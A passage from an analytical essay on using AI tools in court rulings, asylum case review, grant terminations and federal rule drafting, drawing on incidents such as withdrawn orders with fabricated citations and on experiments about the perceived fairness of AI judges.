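These checks mainly examine what the draft contains. Deep Verify may catch a false account of a precedent, but a sentence-by-sentence check cannot detect a fact the draft omits. A duty to edit is also a weak safeguard, because a judge can satisfy it by changing a few words. It matters more that she reads the motions, but the tool is meant to spare her some of that reading. The same court's attorneys already had a duty to check default judgments and still let through claims they should have refused.

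Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, accepts AI for repetitive work but calls its use to generate rulings "problematic". He argues that a tentative ruling greatly influences a judge who has not yet taken a position, even when a human assistant wrote it. A Los Angeles judge outside the pilot likewise told the newspaper that a draft remains a judge's reference point even if she rejects it.

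The experiments on anchoring support this objection in general, though none tested full draft rulings on judges. The court replies that research attorneys and law clerks have always helped with analysis and drafting. That is true, but Hochman's objection applies to them too, so the comparison shows only that the risk is old. Imitating the judge's style may add to the risk. A draft in her own voice may feel like something she has already thought through, so she may read it less critically than a clerk's draft, which sounds like someone else. Nobody appears to have tested this, though a court could easily do so by giving some judges drafts in a neutral style.

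Writing down a provisional view before opening the draft would answer most of the objection. The tool would then save less reading time, but it could still save hours of writing.

The parties may never find out that a judge used Learned Hand. California's rules require judges to consider disclosing their use of generative AI, but do not require them to disclose it. A lawyer who knew that a tentative ruling began as an AI draft could look for facts the software had missed and raise them at the hearing.

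The Michigan Supreme Court uses the same tool to review applications for permission to appeal, in criminal as well as civil cases. Help is useful here because top courts receive far more applications than they can hear. But omissions are hard to discover, because courts often refuse these applications in a sentence or two. If the summary left out an applicant's best argument, the applicant couldn't tell from the refusal.

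The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator takes on more of the decision. It handles construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. The AI assesses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and signs. Both sides have to agree to this beforehand, which makes it fairer than it would be in a public court. But the human starts from a complete draft, so the anchoring objection is at least as strong here. Courts also set aside arbitration awards only on narrow grounds, so the person who signs may be the last one able to correct a mistake about the facts or the law.

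### Two orders that judges withdrew

The best-documented failures come from two federal judges who did not use a specialised drafting tool. On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. His opinion contained quotations that do not appear in the cases it cited and misreported how some of those cases ended. The company's lawyers wrote to him about the errors in July, and he withdrew the opinion.

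Neals later explained what had happened in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, who had asked about it. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, and the court had released the draft before the usual citation check. Neals had already banned such use orally, and he then put the ban in writing.

The second order came from Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi, who in July 2025 temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. The order named parties who were not in the case, described allegations that the complaint did not contain, and misquoted the law. The state's lawyers asked him to clarify the order, and he replaced it. In his letter to Grassley, he wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft the order, and that the court had published an early version without a final review. He now has a second person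 check each draft, and staff attach printed copies of the cases it cites.

In each case, the intern or clerk was supposed to catch the errors first, then whoever checked the draft, and finally the judge. But the court published the orders before the checks were finished, so these incidents show what happens when people skip a review. They provide little evidence of how well a careful review would have worked. A simple remedy is a filing system that accepts an order only after a named person has recorded that the check is done.

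Lawyers for the losing side caught the errors. They had the means and a reason to examine every line, while the winning side had little reason to look. A claimant without a lawyer would have been much less likely to notice a false quotation. The lawyers could also expose both sets of errors by comparing each order with the cases, the complaint or the statute. If the drafts had only left out a helpful precedent, the lawyers might have argued that the judge was wrong, but nobody would have suspected AI.

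The problem is not confined to the United States. A judgment in Quebec in 2026 also cited invented authorities.

### Why incidents do not give an error rate

Counting such cases does not establish that AI errors in rulings are rare or that they are spreading. The error rate is the number of faulty AI-assisted rulings divided by the number of all AI-assisted rulings, and nobody knows either figure.

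Suppose courts issue 10,000 AI-assisted orders in a year and people find serious errors in ten of them. If people discover half of all such errors, there were 20 faulty orders, a rate of 0.2%. If they discover only one in a hundred, there were 1,000, a rate of 10%. Ten known errors are consistent with either rate. Any real total of AI-assisted orders would also be a guess, since judges in most places don't have to disclose that they used AI.

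Publicly known incidents also over-represent fabrications, which anyone can catch by looking them up, and cases with well-paid lawyers on both sides. The count of such incidents may rise because AI use is growing, because tools are getting worse, or only because lawyers have learned to check.

The incidents also do not show that AI makes more mistakes than people do. Human errors seldom make the news, and researchers found the mistaken default judgments in Los Angeles only by auditing the files. Random audits of AI-assisted rulings would show how often they contain errors, if courts recorded which rulings used AI.

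### More cases without lawyers

Courts are unlikely to wait for such audits, because their workload is growing. A 2026 study of US federal courts found that the share of civil cases brought by people without lawyers had risen from 11% to 16.8%. If the number of cases with lawyers stayed the same, cases without them rose by about 63% and total cases by about 7%.

Klapper blames the rising share on chatbots such as ChatGPT, which make it easy for people to write their own claims, and he warns of a "tsunami" of filings. His explanation is plausible, though the rise alone doesn't prove it and he sells a product for courts that are short of time. If he is right, the increase is partly good news, because some of these people would previously have had no access to a court.

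Such cases create more work than their number suggests. A person without a lawyer may leave out a necessary fact or rely on an invented precedent, and a chatbot can turn a two-page complaint into thirty pages of confident argument in which the judge has to find the real claim. Klapper recalls that when he was a law clerk, some cases sat on his desk for nearly a year because he could not find five free hours to read the motions. Without an AI summary, a judge that short of time may read the motions only after a long delay or in a hurry.

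This pressure pushes courts to delegate most in cases without lawyers, where mistakes are least likely to be noticed. CorMedix and the state of Mississippi had lawyers who read the orders closely and complained within weeks. If a court uses AI to handle its growing number of cases in which people have no lawyer, it cannot count on the losing side to catch mistakes, so it will have to check a sample of those rulings itself.

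## Case review and rule drafting in government agencies

Government agencies decide far more cases than courts do, most of them on paper. Many benefits claimants never meet the official who rules on their claim, so they have little chance to point out what a summary of it omits. Agencies also write regulations, and some have begun to use AI models for both kinds of work.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

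The Home Office tested AI summaries of asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, and measured the time saved and the share of faulty summaries. Between May and October 2024, British caseworkers used the summaries in 334 cases, and a comparison group handled 95 cases without them. Caseworkers with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less to review a transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The participants logged their own times, and the department chose the two units in the trial because they were available.

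The 23-minute saving excludes the time specialists spent removing the faulty 9% of summaries beforehand. If specialists take as long to reread a transcript for omissions as caseworkers took to read it without a summary, each check takes three times as long as the summary saves. A full service that kept this check might save no time.

The department also reviewed a sample of decisions and found that similar shares from each group met its quality standard. But the caseworkers had received only summaries that passed the specialists' check, so this result gives no evidence about unchecked summaries. In interviews, caseworkers said the summaries had not influenced their decisions, which is weaker reassurance because people often don't notice when anchoring affects them.

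Only 26 of the 60 caseworkers in the first phase answered the survey. Of these, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information, and 23% (six people) were not fully confident in it. Byline Times (2025), citing the news site Context, reports that half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it gave them incorrect information.

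If that figure is right, the specialists missed many errors. The 334 cases average three to six per caseworker, depending on how many people took part in both phases. For half of the caseworkers to find at least one error in so few cases, roughly 12% to 20% of the summaries they received would have to contain one. This estimate assumes that errors were spread evenly and that those who complained were typical. Some of the errors may also have been trivial.

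The designers had left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple, and some caseworkers said this was why they saved little time. Law students in the default-judgment experiment had links to the evidence and worked faster. The Home Office's policy search tool gives references, but caseworkers must still open the full policy note. The search tool saved them an average of 37 minutes per case, including 25 while writing the decision. *Automating the hostile environment*, a critical account by the digital rights group Open Rights Group, says the search tool is now available to all asylum decision-makers. In a Home Office answer to Parliament in March 2026, a minister still described both tools as pilots.

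In a legal opinion reported by EIN, lawyers argue that the department may have a heightened duty to investigate how well the tools perform before using them on asylum claims. The department could help meet that duty by running a larger trial in which experienced caseworkers read a random sample of transcripts in full and list the material facts before seeing the summaries. This would show how often the summaries omit material facts and how long the check takes.

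### Humanities grants and a ChatGPT prompt

An American agency used a model on individual cases with far less care. In spring 2025, two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending, reviewed grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. The president had ordered agencies to end grants associated with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). One of them, Justin Fox, pasted short grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a "Yes" or "No" with an explanation, in less than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither official read the grant applications.

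ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. It also answered "Yes" for a whaling museum's exhibition, because the description promised an "inclusive" experience. DOGE combined these answers with the agency staff's ratings and listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation. It spared only about 40 grants from the previous administration.

In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, federal judge McMahon (2026) ruled the grant terminations unlawful because they violated freedom of speech and equal protection, and because DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government had argued that any viewpoint discrimination came from ChatGPT. McMahon replied that officials had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. The government could not name one case in which Fox had disagreed with ChatGPT's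 rationale and kept the grant.

Most of the harm came from the prompt. The words "at all" set a threshold close to zero, and a question about each project's main purpose would probably have produced a shorter list. Choosing between those questions is a value judgment about which research to stop funding. Congress had expressly told the agency to support work on minority cultures, so even a model that answered Fox's question perfectly would have applied the wrong test.

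The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated rationale showed no connection with DEI, but the two officials refused. DOGE staff then wrote the termination letters and signed them with his typed name, which McMahon called a "fig leaf".

The judgment offers other agencies two narrow lessons. An agency is responsible for the classifications it adopts from a model, and signing somebody else's decision does not make it the signatory's own. The judgment does not make it unlawful to use ChatGPT in reviewing grants, and the officials would presumably also have lost if they had picked the same projects by hand for the same reasons.

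### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Two older scandals show how automated case review can harm people for years, even when they have a right of appeal. Australia began the Robodebt scheme in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments. Its software compared the income people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Where fortnightly figures were missing, it divided the annual income by 26.

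Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. She correctly reported no income while she was claiming. But her income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the full year, so the software calculates that the agency overpaid her, and she has to find old payslips to prove otherwise. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people in this way.

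Some people appealed and won. But first-level tribunal rulings were not public, and the agency did not challenge them before a higher body, so each ruling cancelled one debt and left the formula in place. A royal commission found in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging had no proper legal basis. Frontline staff objected too. The scheme collapsed only in 2019, when the government conceded in a court case that one such debt was unlawful.

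The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select childcare benefit claims for checking, and one of the model's factors was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality. Officials then examined the selected claims by hand but could not see why the model had selected them. The authority read the law as requiring parents to repay the entire benefit for small errors, which left some families owing tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted that reading until 2019, so appeals failed even when the outcome was plainly harsh. An internal lawyer objected in a 2017 memo, but her superiors did not act on it. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

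The technical lesson of Robodebt applies only partly to language models. Robodebt's error was a single division step repeated in every file, so one court case could expose all of it. A model that summarises late benefits appeals has no single faulty step to identify. It may leave out a misleading phone call in one file and include one in the next, so a tribunal that corrects the first case learns little about the second. However, a model can read payslips and letters that Robodebt's formula did not use, and might have prevented many of the false debts.

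Robodebt's institutional lesson applies almost entirely to AI summaries, because it concerns how agencies respond to evidence of mistakes. Robodebt's managers treated each lost appeal as one person's problem. An agency that uses AI summaries could instead treat a lost appeal as a possible sign of a general fault. If a tribunal finds that a summary omitted a phone call, the agency would check the summary of every other file whose log records a call. Staff who suspect a general fault also need to be able to report it to somebody outside the programme who can suspend the tool.

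### The Transportation Department's drafting plan

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation, which regulates aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains, plans to have Google's Gemini model draft its regulations. The report relied on departmental records and interviews with six staff members. More than 100 employees had watched a demonstration the month before, and one recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft in 30 days, ready for review by the White House's regulatory office.

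The department argues that this would be faster. Complex regulations can take months or years to write, and a delayed safety rule protects nobody until it takes effect. The department also has fewer people to write regulations. Since the change of president in 2025, it has had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys.

Besides asking for speed, Zerzan said the department did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one, according to the meeting notes. "We want good enough," he said, adding that the department was "flooding the zone". Staff members objected that rule writing takes expertise in the subject, in existing regulations and in case law, and that oversights could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One called the plan "wildly irresponsible". Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared it to giving the work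 to a high school intern.

The demonstration gave some grounds for doubt. The presenter typed in a topic from the audience, and Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the regulatory text, the part that people would have to obey. The presenter also reportedly called most of what goes into a preamble, the explanation that precedes the text, "word salad". But an agency gives its reasons in the preamble, and courts examine those reasons when someone challenges a rule.

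Even a model that wrote excellent drafts would save less time than the 80% to 90% figure suggests. Suppose a regulation takes 18 months, three of them spent writing. Cutting the writing time by 85% saves about two and a half months, or 14% of the total. Officials spend the other 15 months gathering evidence, estimating costs, reaching agreement and answering the public. A department can meet a 30-day target for the whole draft only by shortening those steps too, and officials rely on much of that work to judge whether the rule is a good idea.

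### What the department has published since

The plan had produced at least one draft by January 2026. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had used AI on a still-unpublished aviation rule. There appears to be no public record of a final regulation that the department acknowledges as Gemini's work, or of a court ruling on one.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), issued in April, adds safeguards to the department's rule writing. It commits the department to strong public input and to disclosing material information it relies on, and it gives the public an additional opportunity to comment on the most costly rules. It also requires the department to identify at least ten existing regulatory burdens to revoke for every significant new regulation. Revoking them takes more drafting, which gives the department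 a reason to want a fast drafting tool.

A separate AI policy from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate AI results used in final action documents. The version cited here, dated 26 August, still has a placeholder for its effective date. The policy sets no minimum review time and does not say what the employee should check. The four-minute checks in Los Angeles failed, so requiring reviewers to be qualified is weak reassurance by itself.

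### Other drafting and repeal programmes

Other government bodies besides the Transportation Department are turning to AI, but few of their results have been documented. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced an office that would use AI to connect its laws with court rulings and suggest amendments. The government predicted that this would speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%.

In the United States, a DOGE associate named Christopher Sweet built SweetREX, a tool for repealing regulations, and pitched it to the housing department. Skerry describes the tool in *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*, written for Public Citizen, a campaign group that opposes unfettered AI use in regulation. SweetREX would pick regulations to eliminate, draft the proposal, analyse hundreds of thousands of public comments and draft the final rule. Agencies could choose how much human oversight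 to add. The tool was still in development in August 2025, and Skerry says it is unclear whether anyone has used it.

A leaked DOGE presentation from July 2025, which ProPublica also describes, set a goal of eliminating half of all federal regulations. Agencies can reasonably use a model to find outdated rules among thousands of pages, because an official can check each suggestion. But the AI tool SweetREX would both choose the rules to repeal and write the case for repealing them. An official who reads only that case learns little about what the regulation was protecting.

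### Reasons the agency actually weighed

Legislatures delegate rulemaking power to agencies, and nobody can vote out the officials who write the rules. US law therefore requires agencies to explain their rules. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency generally has to publish a proposal, consider the public's comments and issue a final rule with a detailed justification. Courts can set the rule aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

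According to Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, the Supreme Court considers an agency's decision arbitrary if the agency relies on factors Congress did not intend, ignores an important aspect of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or gives an explanation too implausible to credit to expertise. These tests come from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a case about the Transportation Department's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts. The department's road safety agency had dropped the requirement because drivers would probably detach the belts. The court ruled against the agency, in part because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. A proofreader could have checked every sentence of the agency's explanation without finding that omission.

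Courts also judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave when it acted, not by better ones invented for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court has said that the law requires "genuine justifications for important decisions", a phrase McMahon quoted in the grants case.

The reasons an agency gives for a rule have to be its real ones, as a change to the invented regulation on late benefits appeals shows. Suppose officials want to stop accepting misleading phone advice as an excuse for a late appeal because they cannot verify old calls and keep losing the disputes. They ask a model to justify the change, and it writes that written advice gives claimants greater certainty. Members of the public then argue about certainty, and nobody suggests recording calls, which could solve the agency's actual problem, because nobody outside the agency knows what that problem is.

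Officials can safely use a model to explain a rule only if they weighed the reasons before deciding. If they first write down their reasons, the evidence and the alternatives they rejected, a model can turn those notes into a preamble, just as it can write up a ruling that a judge has already made. A model may also suggest a reason they overlooked, and that reason counts as weighed if they check the evidence for it and let it affect the decision. But if officials have already decided and want only a convincing text, the model supplies reasons that played no part in the choice. Ascher notes that models tend to reinforce the premises of their instructions, so a request to explain why the benefits exceed the costs will probably produce that conclusion.

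### Answering public comments

Proposed rules can attract hundreds of thousands of comments, and agencies have to consider them and respond. At two minutes each, 100,000 comments would take one person more than 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. A model can help by quickly grouping the many comments that are copies of the same letter.

Drafting the answers is riskier. A legal aid office might send in records of 300 calls in which the benefits agency gave wrong advice. A model could reply that the agency appreciates the concern but considers written notices sufficient. The comment would then have an answer, even though no official had looked at the records. The office could fairly say that the agency ignored its evidence, but the published reply would make this hard to prove.

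An agency can reduce the risk by having officials read every comment that contains new evidence or comes from someone with direct experience, and a random sample of the rest. The sample will reveal whether the model sorts badly, but it will probably miss a single comment that would have changed the rule. If the model sets aside 95,000 comments as repetitive and officials read a random 500 of them without finding a missed objection, they can be 95% confident that the share of missed objections is below about 0.6%, which could still be about 570 comments.

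### Challenges in court, and the signature as a defence

Ascher sets out two ways to challenge a regulation that a model drafted and officials barely reviewed. The first is to attack its content, because models make mistakes, and a rule that rests on a fabricated study or overlooks an important problem is open to challenge like any other faulty rule. The second is to attack the agency's process. The law requires the agency to consider the relevant factors and the comments, so an official who only proofreads a model's text has not complied, even if the text is sound. Ascher calls arguments of this kind reasonable but untested. In August, SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reported that former federal officials also warn that courts may overturn actions associated with AI.

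The agency can reply that its head adopts the reasons by signing them. Cabinet secretaries have always signed long rules that their staff wrote, and a rule's legal validity does not depend on who wrote the first draft. US courts also normally presume that officials did their duty, and seldom let challengers question officials about how they reached a decision. If the published reasons are sound and fit the evidence, a court may see no need to ask where they came from.

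The grants case weakens this reply but does not refute it. McMahon disregarded the chairman's signature because people without legal authority had made the decision over his objections. A transportation secretary who signs a Gemini draft does have authority, and no outsider has overruled him. The comparison with staff drafting is weaker, because somebody in the agency has weighed the evidence when a secretary relies on an expert's draft, while perhaps nobody has weighed it if a model wrote the draft and the staff only corrected its wording.

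Challengers will probably do better by pointing to ordinary errors than by arguing that officials rubber-stamped a rule. A court can see that a preamble cites a study that does not exist. To show that officials did not think about a rule, a challenger needs evidence of how they spent their time, which agencies rarely publish. Remarks such as "good enough" may help persuade a judge to examine how much thought officials gave a rule before signing it, but they do not prove that any particular rule lacked proper consideration.

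In the grants case, the government first produced 27 documents as its complete record, and none of them mentioned ChatGPT. It produced about 3,700 more, including the material on the prompts, only because the judge ordered it to supplement the record. *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026), the plaintiffs' page on the ACLS site, links to spreadsheets of the staff ratings and DOGE's review, so anyone can now inspect the results.

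Similar evidence about a transportation rule could disappear early. Under its AI policy, the department deletes prompts and outputs after seven days. Staff have to move official records into a proper filing system, but they would need to recognise them within the week. The public had a month to comment on the department's procedures for writing rules, and lawsuits come later still. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. An agency that weighed its reasons would benefit from saving the prompts, drafts and officials' changes in the rule's file, because they may be its best proof that somebody exercised judgment before signing.

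## Whether people accept decisions made with AI

An agency that can prove an official weighed the evidence may win in court, but the person who lost may still think the process was unfair. The public is wary of AI in courts. In a 2025 poll by the National Center for State Courts, 51% of respondents thought AI would do courts more harm than good, and 31% thought it would help courts work faster, according to Court News Ohio's *State Courts Top List of Trusted Government Institutions, Poll Finds*. Such polls ask about AI in general, so researchers learn more by describing one case to many people, varying who decides it, and asking how fair the process was.

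### The robot-court experiments

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) recruited 1,710 Americans and had each read one of three stories about a man called John Smith. In the first, John wants a $2,500 refund for a camera that he says arrived with a smudged lens. In the second, he asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he robs a bank, a teller dies of a heart attack, and a court has to sentence him to between five and fifteen years. John always loses, getting no refund in the first story, no bail in the second and the maximum sentence in the third.

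Each story had several versions. Either a human or an algorithm decided, and participants read that the decision-maker was highly competent. John either had a hearing or did not. In hearings with an algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. The decision method was either a flowchart that anyone could retrace or a process too complex to explain simply. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story.

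| Change to the story | Effect on fairness, first experiment | Effect on fairness, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The method is understandable | +0.31 | +0.30 |

People rated human judges higher than AI judges, by a clear but modest margin. In the second experiment, the gap was about a third of a standard deviation, estimated from the published margins of error. With a gap that size, a random person who read about the human judge would give a higher rating than a random person who read about the algorithm about 59% of the time, ignoring ties.

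Ratings depended more on the type of case than on whether a human or an algorithm decided it. Participants gave an average of 4.4 to an algorithm that imposed the maximum prison sentence and 3.6 to a human arbitrator who refused the camera refund. The gap between ratings of humans and algorithms did not differ measurably across the three stories, although *Algorithms in the court* reviews other research that found it depends on the task.

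Chen and colleagues suggest closing the fairness gap by giving AI judges procedures that human judges often lack. In the bail experiment, participants rated an AI judge that offered a hearing and used an understandable method about as fair as a human judge that did neither. This could matter to a tribunal that decides benefits appeals on paper because it cannot afford hearings.

But the comparison favours the AI judge, because only it gets the better procedure. The gap was 0.65 points when both judges held a hearing and 0.52 when neither did, a difference that could be due to chance. A court that already hears both sides and explains its rulings could do little more to make up for replacing its judges with AI.

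Beliefs about accuracy explained about 29% of the gap, and beliefs about thoroughness explained 27%. Whether the judge understood John's perspective explained 12%, and whether John felt he could voice his arguments explained only 2%. Chen and colleagues infer that people may come to see AI judges as fair once the technology proves more accurate. That may be too hopeful, since participants had already read that the algorithm was highly competent. They also rated fairness before accuracy, so some may have rated the algorithm as less accurate because they already disliked it.

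### When a human reviews the recommendation

The robot-court experiments tested only judges who decide alone, but courts mostly use AI to assist a human. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) added a human judge who consults an algorithm's recommendation but makes the final decision. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, this arrangement eliminated the fairness gap, even when the human barely checked the recommendation.

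That result is good news for courts that want public support but worrying for the people whose cases they decide. The attorneys in Los Angeles who had about four minutes per default request let through claims they should have refused. If the public reacts as the participants did, a court could add the same hurried check to a faulty AI system and still look fair. The researchers call this risk "human-washing".

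A smaller study, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), found similar results. It gave 264 people a legal decision and varied who had supposedly made it. Participants rated AI judges as less fair, but saw little difference between human judges and a human working with AI. If the three groups were equal in size, each had only 88 people, so the study could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation.

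Reactions to AI judges differ between racial and political groups. A seminar summary from ACLE (2025), the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics, describes one of the larger experiments, with more than 4,800 observations. Black participants saw a smaller gap between human and AI judges than White participants did. In the published results, human review closed the gap completely for White and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a US study by Kim and Peng in which most people preferred human judges, but racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority group did. One possible reason is that people who distrust human judges see less harm in replacing them with AI and less benefit in having a human review the AI's decisions.

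In other studies, people were less favourable to AI assistance. Chen and colleagues noted in 2022 that Ric Simmons had found people sceptical of judges who use predictive algorithms. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) summarises a study in which people had the most trust in judges who relied on their own expertise and less in judges assisted by AI. The findings may differ because the studies asked different questions. Someone can consider a procedure fair and still think less of a judge who needs AI to help with it.

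### Reasons that mention the case

Many agencies have to give reasons for their decisions, which may also affect how people see an automated decision. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested this with 4,250 people in Germany. Participants read about a refugee who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother seeking a daycare place and a student applying for a master's course. Either a human or an automated system decided, and the decision came with one of five kinds of explanation:

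- the result alone
- a statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations
- the general criteria
- the criteria and how they led to this result
- the criteria and what would have had to be different for another result

Decisions seemed fairer with the last two explanations, which dealt with the individual case, than with abstract reasons or none. These explanations helped automated decisions more than human ones, which narrowed the gap in perceived fairness and in some cases effectively closed it. This is stronger evidence for giving reasons than the robot-court result, where an understandable method helped both kinds of judge about equally.

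But participants could not check whether the reasons were true or complete. A refusal of the late benefits appeal would probably seem fairer if it gave accurate details about the hospital stay, even if it never mentioned the phone call. Language models make it easy to write reasons specific to each case, so an agency could raise its fairness ratings this way without making better decisions.

### Imagined losses and real ones

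Reading about John Smith's bail hearing in a study is very different from going to jail. In a dispute over money, study participants don't need the money to pay their rent, and they don't know which facts the judge left out. Someone who loses a real case knows her own story and may notice the omission at once, or may be too upset by the result to judge the process separately.

Some evidence suggests that people affected by a decision care more about the result than about whether a human or an AI made it. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues studied 329 people who were allocated university course topics. The procedure was the same for everyone, but some were told that a lecturer had decided and others that an AI had. How people perceived the allocation depended on whether they liked their topic, not on who had supposedly chosen it. In a laboratory experiment on rule-breaking,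 participants also rated human and algorithmic penalties about equally fair, except that they preferred a human who chose a lighter penalty. An unwanted course topic is a small loss, though, and neither experiment shows how a parent would react to losing custody in court.

Pew Charitable Trusts' *Experience with state courts highlights areas for improvement* (2025), a poll that was not about AI, found that one in three US adults lived in a household that had been involved in a court case. People in these households gave courts a D or F twice as often as others did, and even those who had won were often critical. A court therefore cannot assume that winners will be satisfied, or that its users rate it as the general public does.

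The robot-court and German experiments recruited members of the public, not litigants. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) warns that AI use in UK justice is significantly outpacing independent evidence about its effects on the people the system serves. Randomised trials like the one in Pakistan could provide that evidence. Before and after the parties learn the result, researchers could ask them how fair the process was. They could also compare winners with losers and record who appeals and who complies.

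### What judges would keep for themselves

Judges have watched many people lose, and some doubt that an AI could take their place. For Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025), in *Interacting with AI at Work*, 12 UK judges discussed their work in three focus groups. Five sat on the Supreme Court, one on the Court of Appeal, five on the High Court and one in a county court. They were open to using AI for many tasks, but drew lines:

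| Task | View expressed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Making the final evaluative judgment | Keep | A judge must notice when logic leads to an unjust result |
| Finding facts at trial | Keep | The answer may depend on who is telling the truth |
| Sending someone to prison or taking children into care | Keep | People expect a human to decide |
| Writing judgments in the highest courts | Keep | Choosing the words is part of the judging |
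| Setting out the facts on appeal | Could delegate | A lower court has already found them, and the work is tedious |
| Drafting in high-volume courts | Could delegate in part | It would save time |
| Rewriting a ruling for the public or a child | Could delegate | The decision has already been made |

One judge contrasted prison and care cases with a £500 dispute over a second-hand car, where a "cheap and cheerful" tool might do. Another valued the way five Supreme Court judges argue a case through and may disagree. Research on correlated errors gives this view some support, since five copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes and so be a poor substitute for five judges.

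Several judges also spoke of "catharsis", the relief a losing party can feel after someone has listened and explained the result. This seems to conflict with the robot-court finding that a sense of voice explained only 2% of the gap, but participants in that experiment did value a hearing and did not seem to think that only a human could provide one. Neither study collected the views of real losing parties, so the judges may be right about them or may be overestimating the comfort their own presence gives.

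Twelve mostly senior judges do not represent the whole judiciary, and judges have an interest in believing that their work needs a human. But judges are not hostile to AI in general. Solovey and colleagues also describe a representative survey in Portugal, in which judges were wary of robot judges but enthusiastic about AI clerks. In the Northwestern survey, most of the US federal judges who replied had already used an AI tool.

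### Acceptance and the right to decide

A participant in the UK study imagined society concluding that a human should decide whether to take children from their families "as a matter of principle", even if AI would do it better. This is a claim about who has the right to decide, which fairness ratings can neither prove nor refute. The discussion also raised the possibility that attitudes might change after 15 years of AI making other decisions. If they did, judges would know that people had come to accept such decisions, but would still not know whether that acceptance was justified.

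Surveys often call this kind of acceptance "legitimacy." *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* asked participants, "How legitimate do you believe the judge's decision-making process was?" A high score means participants believed the judge acted properly. To find out whether she did, someone has to check whether she had legal authority, heard both sides and considered the evidence.

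People may accept an unfair process, as the results on minimal review suggest, and they may reject an accurate one because a machine carried it out. They may also want a service that they don't consider especially fair. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), respondents gave an average of 3.29 out of 5 when asked whether the benefits of AI in legal consultation outweigh the risks, and 3.28 for mediation. Their average rating of AI recommendations as trustworthy, fair and unbiased was 2.92. It may be sensible for someone who can't afford a lawyer to hold both views.

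Acceptance still matters. Chen and colleagues argued in 2022 that the fairness gap is a reason to prefer human judges, though not necessarily a decisive one. They cited research that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. Their own experiments measured ratings, not obedience, so whether AI judges would reduce compliance is unknown. Public opinion is also relevant when a legislature can choose among several lawful procedures, for example when deciding whether small claims should go to an AI first.

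Public acceptance cannot replace the rights of the person whose case is being decided. Linna and Linna count the right to be heard, an impartial judge and timely notice among the usual elements of a fair trial, and treat the option to appeal to a human judge as an important safeguard. Even if 90% of the public thought a one-minute review was fair enough, the benefits claimant would still have lost without anyone considering her phone call. Two businesses that choose AI arbitration have agreed to take the risk that evidence will be overlooked, but survey respondents have no authority to agree to it on her behalf.

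### Telling people that AI was used

A court that discloses its use of AI may lose some trust. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a loss of perceived legitimacy. *LLM or Human?* (2026) adds that trust fell less among people who already had positive views of AI. It also cites a study in which readers trusted the quality of a text as much as before but thought its creator was less qualified.

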